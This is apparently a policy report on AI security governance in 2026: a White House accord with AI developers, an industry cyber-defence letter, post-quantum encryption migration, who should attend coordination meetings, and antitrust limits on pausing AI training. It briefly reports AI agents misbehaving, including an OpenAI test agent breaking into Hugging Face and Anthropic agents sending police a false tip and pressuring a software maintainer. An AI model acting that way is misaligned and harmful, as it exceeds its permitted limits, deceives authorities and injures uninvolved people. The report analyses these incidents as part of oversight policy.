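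A victim's lawyers may still advise silence, since a report could later help someone sue. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information reduces some of this risk. It protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. When the task force met, the law was due to expire in December. The task force can only recommend that Congress renew it.

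### Deadlines for December and January

On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which took the place of xAI, another of Musk's companies. The White House then announced dates for carrying out the accord (quoted in CNA, 2026). An outsider could check some of the accord's steps more easily than others.

| Step | Deadline | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
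|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company names the team's head | Whether executives heed its warnings |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, and its confirmation that it has a contract | What the auditor may examine, and what it finds |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself | Whether staff follow the process |
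| Hold a meeting of the board committee | 31 January 2027 | The date and the members, if the company gives them | What the directors saw and decided |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them | Whether the standards are strict |

The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but they only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, so a company could try, miss that date and still have kept its commitment.

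Board committees are easiest to check at Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia because publicly traded companies have to disclose their main committees, and stock exchange rules define when a director counts as independent. Privately held developers don't have to disclose theirs, so outsiders would have to rely on what the companies choose to announce.

The auditor offers the best opportunity for an outside check because it is a separate organisation that journalists can question. It could publish a one-page letter stating which systems it examined, over what period, and what the company refused to show it. The letter would expose a limit like the one OpenAI set in August, and it need not reveal trade secrets.

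Oddly, companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before they must have minimum standards. An auditor could use January to help a company write better standards, but would then be judging its own advice.

### The case for self-policing and the case against

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies signed it 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the dated milestones followed 65 days later. The TSA acted faster after the Colonial attack, but it already had the legal power to act. A new law on AI would probably have taken much longer, and CISA's slow progress with its incident-reporting rule suggests that the detailed requirements would have taken years more.

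Zuckerberg called the commitments a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who frequently criticizes the administration's AI policy, welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign that AI needed "serious, sustained attention at the highest levels of government", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

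Warner nevertheless thought the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative. He complained that nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, or whether he would develop safety standards or review the most advanced models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as public relations. All three belong to the opposition and spoke during an election campaign, but the White House could answer Warner's question about authority by publishing Clayton's powers.

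The lack of a common standard is a more serious weakness than the lack of penalties. Under the accord, an auditor asks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. A developer could set itself easy targets, meet them and pass. INPO holds nuclear plants to the best practice in their industry, but auditors cannot do the same with AI companies as long as each company has its own standards.

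Even Zuckerberg described the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The companies could write these standards at the regular meetings they promised to hold, perhaps borrowing the definition of a control incident from guidance US agencies published in October. But the 3 December milestones set no date for a common standard.

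## Industry-wide appeals in 2026: cyber defence and encryption

The White House accord deals with how six companies handle their own models. Hospitals, banks and water utilities have no models to control, but criminals can use AI against them. Two appeals in 2026 addressed such organisations directly. In August more than 100 companies and other bodies signed an open letter on cyber defence, and in December US security agencies urged operators of important computer systems to replace their encryption. The agencies could name the algorithms to install, whereas the letter's signatories asked each organisation to identify and fix its own worst weaknesses.

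### Mythos and the April standards meeting

The alarm began in April with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. With early access, a software company can use the model to find flaws in its code, repair them and send out updates before criminals get a model of similar ability. Organisations without access also benefit if they install the updates, though many owners never installed the patches for the DNS and Log4j flaws. The advantage ends once another developer releases a comparable model without restrictions.

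Models like Mythos can find weaknesses in AI systems as well as in ordinary software. Later that month, specialists met just outside Washington to discuss how companies should protect the AI systems they were installing, as Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, reported. Several of the groups represented there publish advice that security staff follow around the world:

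- NIST writes technical standards and frameworks for managing risk.
- The SANS Institute trains and certifies security staff.
- OWASP, a community of volunteers, publishes free guides and lists of the most serious weaknesses in software, including one for applications built on language models.
- The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include large AI and cloud companies, produces shared guidance and open-source tools for securing AI systems.

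Goldman found the guidance fragmented, with overlapping frameworks, competing recommendations and little agreement on where to start. Rob van der Veer, who led the session and founded OWASP's AI Exchange, wanted the groups to align their advice so that companies had one path to follow.

But the participants had not agreed on what it means to measure an AI system's security. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning pointed out that existing tests mostly measure how well a model performs security tasks, such as finding flaws in other software. A model could do very well on those tests and still be easy for an attacker to manipulate. Apostol Vassilev of NIST added that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt, so companies have to keep attacking their own systems and updating the defences. If he is right, a standard for AI security would have to describe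 a continuing process, which would be harder for an inspector to check than whether a computer uses a named algorithm.

McGraw also warned that AI companies can overstate the danger. "Security loves a good story with a flaming pile of broken stuff," he said. He remained optimistic, because banks and other businesses had learned to secure ordinary software after it spread through their operations in the 1990s.

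### The letter of 27 August

The open letter appeared one day after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months". According to Axios's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, along with other cloud and AI companies, cybersecurity firms, telecoms and financial companies, and think tanks. Axios's list does not include hospitals or water utilities, whose protection the letter emphasised most.

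The letter asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an attack in progress, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes worked. An operator that cannot update a machine without interrupting an essential service should protect the machine another way. Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners should keep testing defences against the most capable models, share what they learn about attackers and help operators install protective tools.

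The letter called on governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack the staff or budget for it, coordinate responses across borders, and expand "trusted access programs", which would extend the idea behind the Mythos release to many more defenders. It called on frontier developers to provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help. Such access could have helped Hugging Face in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs.

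Axios noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no specific investments. Microsoft and Google had at least named sums at the White House meeting of August 2021. The letter proposed three good measures of progress: how many organisations had protection, how quickly defenders contained attacks and whether fixes worked. But it did not say who would collect the figures or what counted as protection. It also gave no starting figures, so the signatories could not show a year later that anything had improved.

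The letter is also less useful to the organisations that need the most help. A large bank has staff who can decide which of its weaknesses is the most dangerous, but a small water utility may have to hire someone to do this while experienced incident responders are scarce. Many signatories sell the tools or services the letter recommends, so they had a commercial interest in the appeal as well as useful knowledge of the threat.

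The letter asked surprisingly little of developers about their own agents. It asked them to make sure that others can trace and identify an agent, and to share good practice in monitoring. It did not ask them to isolate their tests better, although poor isolation had contributed to all the break-ins that the four large developers disclosed that summer and autumn.

A general appeal can still help people inside an organisation. CISA's advocacy helped open-source specialists at technology companies, and a letter signed by OpenAI and Microsoft could help a hospital's security manager ask the board for money.

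### Attacks and rumours in the autumn

The letter came during a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure. Axios reported that in one, on US water systems, AI had apparently written the script that attackers used to exploit a weakness. More attacks followed, and La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* mentions "a spate of cyberattacks" before the December warning. The increase does not show that AI carried out the attacks, because criminals attacked hospitals and pipelines long before they had capable models.

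Anthropic itself confirmed the two cases it disclosed in October, in which its agents sent police a false tip and pressured a software maintainer. No criminal had directed those agents. On 4 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This forecast should not count as a confirmed attack.

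An alarming rumour about encryption spread in the autumn. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers. People online took the link as a hint of disaster. Weis replied that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

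In one version of the rumour, AI had cracked RSA-2048, a common form of the encryption that protects banking and e-mail. Nobody has confirmed this. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind two of the newest encryption standards. Its unreleased models had found a way to attack some of the underlying problems with a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary machine. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to break today's encryption. Anthropic said the finding had no practical consequences for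 systems in use, though it lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics of the two standards.

CIRG agreed that the method was far from practical. At the sizes people use, it would take vastly more computation than already known attacks, which were also infeasible. But in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG also expects researchers to improve the method soon, and it is an open question whether the improvements will ever threaten a real system. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits said such findings were hard to verify because the machines they concern do not exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

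Anthropic had shared its results with several of the group's members on 16 November. The two weeks of private review let the company publish an outside assessment alongside its results, which was the best protection against exaggeration. But as with the DNS flaw in 2008, people without the details began guessing once they heard an announcement was coming. Anthropic could have reduced the panic by announcing the publication date and saying that no system in use was at risk.

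Some uncertainty remained after the papers appeared. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had received a briefing on "something" important and could not yet give all the details. His statement may refer to an unpublished finding, but it doesn't establish that any laboratory has broken a system in use.

### The encryption warning of December

On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised those who own, operate or supply national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. National security systems carry sensitive military, government and intelligence information. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat".

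The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they did not say which cryptography they meant.

Considering how long a secret has to last helps reconcile the two texts. A foreign intelligence service can copy encrypted messages today and store them until it has a machine that can read them, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing* quotes the NSA as saying that adversaries are already doing this. A military plan or medical record that must stay private for 30 years may therefore need new encryption long before anyone can break the old kind, while a password that its owner changes next month is much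 less at risk.

British officials supported faster action but sounded less urgent. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to work towards the agency's existing timetable, and said most other users needed "a measured approach". According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the agency did not see Anthropic's research as a real threat to the two lattice-based standards.

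Eight companies backed the American guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their joint statement urged organisations to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible and said the companies were working to help them do so (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security*, 2026). The statement gave no date for the companies to finish their own migrations. Their support still has practical value because they run much of the software and cloud computing that will deliver the new encryption to everyone else.

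The agencies' joint statement contains the government's plan to bring together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and infrastructure operators. The NSA's advice helps explain this choice of participants. Some devices use a permanent cryptographic component to check whether their software is genuine. If the component's algorithm becomes obsolete, the owner may have to replace the device, so chip makers need to build in the new algorithms before the sale. Cloud providers can update encryption for many customers at once, and infrastructure operators know which old machines they can't switch off.

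AI developers have findings to contribute, but they are also targets for theft. Someone who steals an unpublished method of attacking encryption gets a head start on defenders. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group, told CBS News that AI companies should secure their models "like the national security assets they've become".

### Eight years of public testing

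NIST finished the recommended standards more than two years before the warning. They replace older methods of public-key cryptography, including RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. These methods let two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key for their communication, and let a computer sign a message or program so that others can check where it came from.

In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. It received 82 submissions, accepted 69 as complete and published them so that anyone could try to break them. It narrowed the field over several rounds, judging the algorithms on speed and size as well as security, because an algorithm that works in a data centre may be too slow for a bank card. In July 2022 it chose four algorithms to standardise. It then published drafts for comment and issued the first three final standards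 in August 2024.

The public attacks were essential to the process. In 2022, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, five years after its designers had submitted it. NIST had just kept it in the competition for further study. If NIST had adopted SIKE in an emergency in 2017, governments and companies might have spent years installing an insecure method.

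The long process also gave users time to prepare. The NSA published its own list of required algorithms in 2022. In August 2023, a year before the final standards, CISA (2023), the NSA and NIST were telling organisations to plan their migration. In March 2026, slides by Stern (2026) listed ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for digital signatures, each with its NIST standard number. By December, the NSA could tell suppliers exactly what to build, and buyers could cite the standard numbers in contracts.

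Yet Anthropic's papers call into question the mathematics behind these two standards. CIRG still recommends moving to them, because breaking the older methods would take a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It advises users to choose the highest security level their systems can support and to consider combining algorithms based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives.

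### What one organisation has to change

Before an organisation can migrate to post-quantum encryption, it has to find where it already uses encryption. A hospital, for example, may use it in its website, staff logins, wireless network, e-mail and medical devices. A supplier may have built encryption into a scanner without telling the hospital which algorithm it uses. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that migration can take years, partly because many applications and devices come with their own encryption and each needs a separate update.

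Servers that handle web connections are often the quickest to improve. They use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), and only its latest version, TLS 1.3, supports the combination of old and new encryption methods that the NSA recommends. The agency says updating these servers often requires only a change of settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

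The hospital then has to replace its digital certificates, which prove the identity of computers and people, and apply its suppliers' updates. Organisations that write their own software also have to sign it again with the new algorithm. Once everything works, the administrators should switch off the old settings, because an attacker might otherwise make two computers use them. They should isolate and monitor any machine they cannot update.

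Finally, the organisation has to be ready to change algorithms again, which security specialists call crypto-agility. A new device needs enough memory and processing power to run a different algorithm later, and its buyer should ask for this before signing the contract. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor said that critical infrastructure operators with little money or staff would find migration hardest. He has a commercial interest in migration, but the long list of tasks supports his claim.

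| Who | Date | What they should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | Require quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases |
| US civilian agencies | End of 2030 | Change how the most important systems agree on keys |
| US civilian agencies | End of 2031 | Change digital signatures on those systems |
| US civilian agencies | 2035 | Migrate the remaining systems, depending on risk and available products |
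| Organisations following UK advice | 2028 | Set goals, find their encryption and make a first plan |
| Organisations following UK advice | 2031 | Complete the most urgent changes |
| Organisations following UK advice | 2035 | Complete the migration |

The American dates for civilian agencies come from a June 2026 memo, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which followed an executive order the same month. The order gave agencies 30 days to appoint someone to lead the migration, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, as Otto says, but only for the most important systems. The memo still allows until 2035 for the rest.

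### Faster adoption, slower invention

An emergency can speed up the adoption of a finished standard far more than the writing of a new one. A government can hasten adoption by bringing forward a deadline, refusing to buy old equipment or paying for more engineers. President Trump's June order brought the deadline for the government's most important systems forward by about five years. No order could have similarly shortened the eight years NIST took to develop its standards, because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. When NIST chose HQC in 2025 as a backup method for agreeing on keys, it expected the standard to take until 2027 to finish.

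AI might shorten this work. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber adviser now at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks designers should use AI to develop future standards if Anthropic's results hold up. Developers could test proposed algorithms with their best models and publish what failed as well as what worked, as CIRG has asked them to. However, a better model next year might still find a weakness that this year's models missed.

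The December warning is not yet evidence that an emergency speeds up adoption. The June order and the January purchasing rule both came before it, and Britain kept its existing dates. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that organisations could not replace all their encryption "tomorrow" but could make a plan. The first useful evidence will be a count of systems that have changed, and the NSA has told organisations to track and report those that haven't.

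The August letter is a harder test because it mixed old problems with new ones. Many of the weaknesses it listed, such as unpatched software, weak passwords and staff accounts with more access than they need, already had remedies. Organisations had neglected these remedies for years, so a finished standard is not enough to produce action. The signatories could have chosen one remedy and set a deadline for adopting it. Cloud providers, for instance, could have required every customer's administrators to use two-factor authentication by the end of the year, and then published how many did.

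They could not have done this for the newer problems. The letter asked developers to make AI agents "traceable and accountable", but hospitals and cloud companies had no agreed standard for checking an agent's identity. In April, specialists had also failed to agree on how to measure the security of an AI system. More urgency in August would not have produced the missing tests, but the signatories could still have named a body to write them, funded it and asked for a first draft by a fixed date.

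## Who should attend

The US announcement of December 2026 named participants ranging from AI developers to infrastructure operators. This group suits the replacement of encryption, but it would not suit every task that a meeting on AI security might take on. For example, domain registries helped stop the Conficker worm by blocking its domain names, but they would have had no role at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

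### A rule drawn from the cases

A convener should first decide on the measure, then invite the people who can carry it out, those who would suffer if it failed, and somebody who can hold the others to their commitments. One participant can fill two of these roles. For example, an American nuclear utility runs its own reactors and also suffers if another utility has an accident.

The DNS and Conficker groups moved quickly because their members could change the software or block the names themselves. Those who would suffer from a failure often know things that other participants do not. Pipeline companies, for example, warned that the TSA's early requirements could interrupt the flow of fuel. Promises held best where somebody could enforce them. The NIH could withhold grants after Asilomar, and the NRC could keep the Peach Bottom reactors shut, but nobody has such power over the signatories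 of the Paris Call.

One objection is that engineers speak less freely in front of a regulator. INPO's inspectors avoid this by interviewing staff in confidence and letting the NRC read the evaluations afterwards. A convener could similarly keep the regulator out while engineers discuss what went wrong, and bring it in when they agree who will do what and by when.

### Three agendas

| Agenda | Who can carry it out | Who would suffer if it failed | Who could enforce it |
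|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw | Maintainers and vendors of the affected software, cloud providers | Operators that run it, such as hospitals and banks | A coordinator who controls the publication date, large customers |
| Limits on training | All developers near the frontier, and the cloud and chip companies that supply them | Almost everyone | A regulator with a new law behind it |
| Restoring services after an attack | The operator, its suppliers, network companies, specialists in incident response | Patients or customers, local authorities | The regulator of that sector |

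An AI developer belongs in the patching group if its model found the flaw or can help maintainers check the repair. It matters to restoring services mainly when its own agent caused the damage, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If a criminal has locked a hospital's files, the hospital needs its software suppliers and neighbouring hospitals more urgently than it needs an AI developer. Chip makers might help monitor limits on training, but they could do little to help a hospital reopen its emergency department.

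Limits on training are the hardest case. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed checkpoints at which developers would need evidence that a model of a certain capability had specific safety properties before going further. He also suggested limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI, but thought companies could evade those more easily, according to NDTV Profit. Such limits would fail if an important developer stayed away, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. The people who would suffer from a failure are too numerous to invite, and no authority can yet enforce a limit. A meeting could therefore usefully draft the safety tests but should leave the limits to legislatures.

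### Investors and insurers

Investors can pay in instalments, ask for a seat on the board, demand regular information or reserve a veto over certain decisions. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, but the total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. An investor could make an outside audit a condition of funding in the same way.

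There appears to be no prominent case of an investor doing this for AI security. Many investors lack the bargaining power because a popular developer can raise money elsewhere. Amazon and Google did not get board seats when they invested in Anthropic in 2023. Investors may also push the other way, as when Microsoft and others pressed for Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. A convener might not know which investors to invite. In Hendrix (2026), *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that private funding is so opaque that many innovators do not know who is behind their own money.

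Insurers have attached conditions to ordinary cybersecurity policies. They can ask about a customer's defences before selling a policy, charge more if those defences are weak and cancel the policy if the answers were false. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout, and the company agreed to give up the policy.

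A few insurers have begun to apply this method to AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, has agents tested against its own standard and arranges cover for businesses whose agents pass. The cover applies to agents that companies sell to customers, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Other insurers are pulling back. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard wording to American liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI, and those that exclude this risk have no reason to inspect it.

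Investors and insurers do not belong in a group repairing a secret flaw, because they cannot fix it and might trade on the knowledge. Insurers should attend meetings on restoring services, since they often choose and pay the specialists who help victims recover. Both could attend meetings on outside audits if they are prepared to write the audits into their contracts.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

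A developer of open-weight models can help in an emergency, even though it cannot withdraw models it has already published. It decides what to publish next, and it can warn others which dangerous abilities a published model has. Defenders need to know how soon attackers will have these abilities, and the developer may know first. Other companies may object to inviting it, fearing that it will use what it learns about their models to build one that anybody can download. A convener can address this by inviting the developer to discuss safeguards and release decisions while keeping details of rivals' unreleased models off the agenda.

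An agreement among American developers would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months unless Chinese developers joined it. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack in July. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025.

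The case against them is strongest for unpatched flaws. Since 2021 China has required makers of software and network products to report flaws in them to a ministry within two days, and the ministry might pass the reports to the intelligence services. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code before it released patches. The American developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. A White House official has said that Moonshot AI used one of Anthropic's models in this way to develop Kimi K3.

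These objections do not rule out talks on warning formats, emergency contacts or limits on training, none of which requires anyone to reveal an unpatched flaw. China's registry quickly helped against Conficker once the group asked. Governments should probably lead such talks, because a Chinese company cannot promise much without its government's consent.

### Victims, maintainers and civil society

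An organisation that has suffered an AI incident can describe what the developer's report leaves out, such as whom it tried to call and which tools failed. Hugging Face is best placed to do this. But a victim may be preparing a lawsuit, and its experience may be unusual. Few hospitals, for example, could have shut out the agents as Hugging Face did. A convener should invite more than one victim, including a small organisation.

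Open-source maintainers are often the only people who can accept a fix into the official version of a program, so leaving them out of a discussion on patching would be like leaving the registries out of the Conficker group. However, a convener cannot invite the maintainers of thousands of projects, and volunteers who travel to Washington lose time they could spend fixing code. Foundations such as Apache can represent maintainers at meetings on general policy, but for a particular flaw the convener needs the person who maintains the affected code, and should pay them for their time.

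Civil-society groups can raise questions that companies would rather avoid, and they can tell the public when a promise lapses. Critics of Asilomar had to raise such questions outside the meeting, and the questions persisted. The guests at Bletchley in 2023 included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of technology companies. These groups have no systems to repair, and each extra person makes a leak more likely, which is a good reason to exclude them from discussion of an unpatched flaw but a poor reason to exclude them from discussion of limits on training or the content of an audit.

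### Two membership experiments

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board, which President Biden had ordered the year before. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, as well as a governor, a mayor, academics and civil-rights leaders. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, deliberately left out social media companies, which excluded Meta, then the most prominent American developer of open-weight models. The board also had no members from hospitals or banks.

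In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework, developed with its AI Safety and Security Board, that divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, developers, operators, civil society and governments. This was useful preparation because it assigned responsibilities before anything had gone wrong. But the board could not make its members comply, and it depended on one administration. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees before anyone had time to measure whether the framework had changed anything.

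The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, admitted only developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members can therefore discuss sensitive matters without negotiating a new contract each time.

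The Forum has survived a change of government, but its small membership limits what it can do. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any start-up is a member. Hugging Face therefore could not use the Forum to find out whose agents were attacking. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also testified that antitrust law made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

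### Competitors in one room

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few types of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Sharing details of a software flaw is relatively safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing legitimate information about cyber threats.

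An agreement to pause training is much riskier, because it limits what companies produce. Felstead (2026) compares several designs in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still hold up another's product. A formal pact with notifications, checks and penalties would work best, but those features would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a legal defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

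Companies that meet at a government's invitation can still break antitrust law. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about oil companies, that officials' knowledge or approval could not excuse a price agreement that Congress had not authorised. Participants should therefore agree on a written agenda, have a lawyer present, and avoid discussing prices, customers and launch dates.

Amodei asked for more certainty in his September essay, writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that his company, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. The two men may have had different conversations in mind. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the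 law firm Holland & Knight, quotes Amodei as saying that some coordination on the pace of development was "legally challenging", and such coordination goes well beyond comparing safety methods.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together. He was giving a personal view, but it matters because his agency would help enforce the law. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

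Guidance would be quick to issue and easy to withdraw, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. In September, for example, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Statements of support for an idea are weak evidence of an agreement, but company lawyers will still have noticed the suit.

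The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks, including loss of control. It would also protect agreements to delay training or release if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company sued over such an agreement would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risk overall.

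The bill follows the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which includes a similar antitrust protection. Just Security's article supports the bill, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind it. The protection for sharing information is well designed and would let even a small company warn a rival quickly. The protection for delays is more troubling because the notices would be secret, so the public would not learn what competitors had agreed to hold back.

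### Voluntary agreements and open meetings

The government already has one way to protect competitors that cooperate. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, lets the president or a delegated official arrange a voluntary agreement among companies when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first consult the FTC chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of medical equipment during the pandemic.

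Section 708 does not expire with most of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). As of February 2026, the other provisions were due to lapse on 30 September. Using section 708 to share scarce security engineers during attacks on water systems would be close to its original purpose. Using it to limit AI training would be harder to justify, and an article in Lawfare expresses doubt that the part of the Act containing section 708 was meant for governing frontier AI.

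The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also affects who may listen. When an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice, it must normally balance the membership, announce meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. It can close a session that would reveal classified information or trade secrets. The Act does not cover meetings where people exchange facts or give only their own opinions, or groups that mainly carry out operations. A group that swaps reports of software flaws can therefore probably meet in private, but one that recommends a common rule to the government would probably have to meet in public. Activities under a section 708 agreement are exempt from the Act.

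The homeland security secretary can also exempt a committee. The department did so for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Log4j flaw, and for a council where infrastructure companies and officials discussed threats in confidence. It dismissed the board's members in January 2025 and abolished the council that March. A new convening would need a similar exemption for operators to describe their weaknesses frankly.

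### Small groups and large ones

In both the DNS and Conficker efforts, a few people made the main decisions. A small group keeps secrets better and can meet at short notice, but it may overlook people it has never met, and those people have little reason to accept its decisions.

The more a measure burdens outsiders and the harder it is to reverse, the stronger the case for a large meeting. Few people will object if a handful of engineers secretly repair a flaw, provided that the repair works and they explain it afterwards. But a limit on training could determine which companies survive and delay some medical or scientific tools, so the people affected can fairly demand a say beforehand.

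A convener can let a small group act at once and require it to explain its decision to a larger group by a fixed date. The larger group should be able to end or change the measure, because otherwise it can only listen. It should also receive a list of who made the decision. The White House coordination group of July 2026 has yet to provide a full list.

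## Who pays

The Conficker group relied almost entirely on volunteers, who blocked domain names for months until many of them burned out. Longer efforts need funding, and AI security involves four separate costs.

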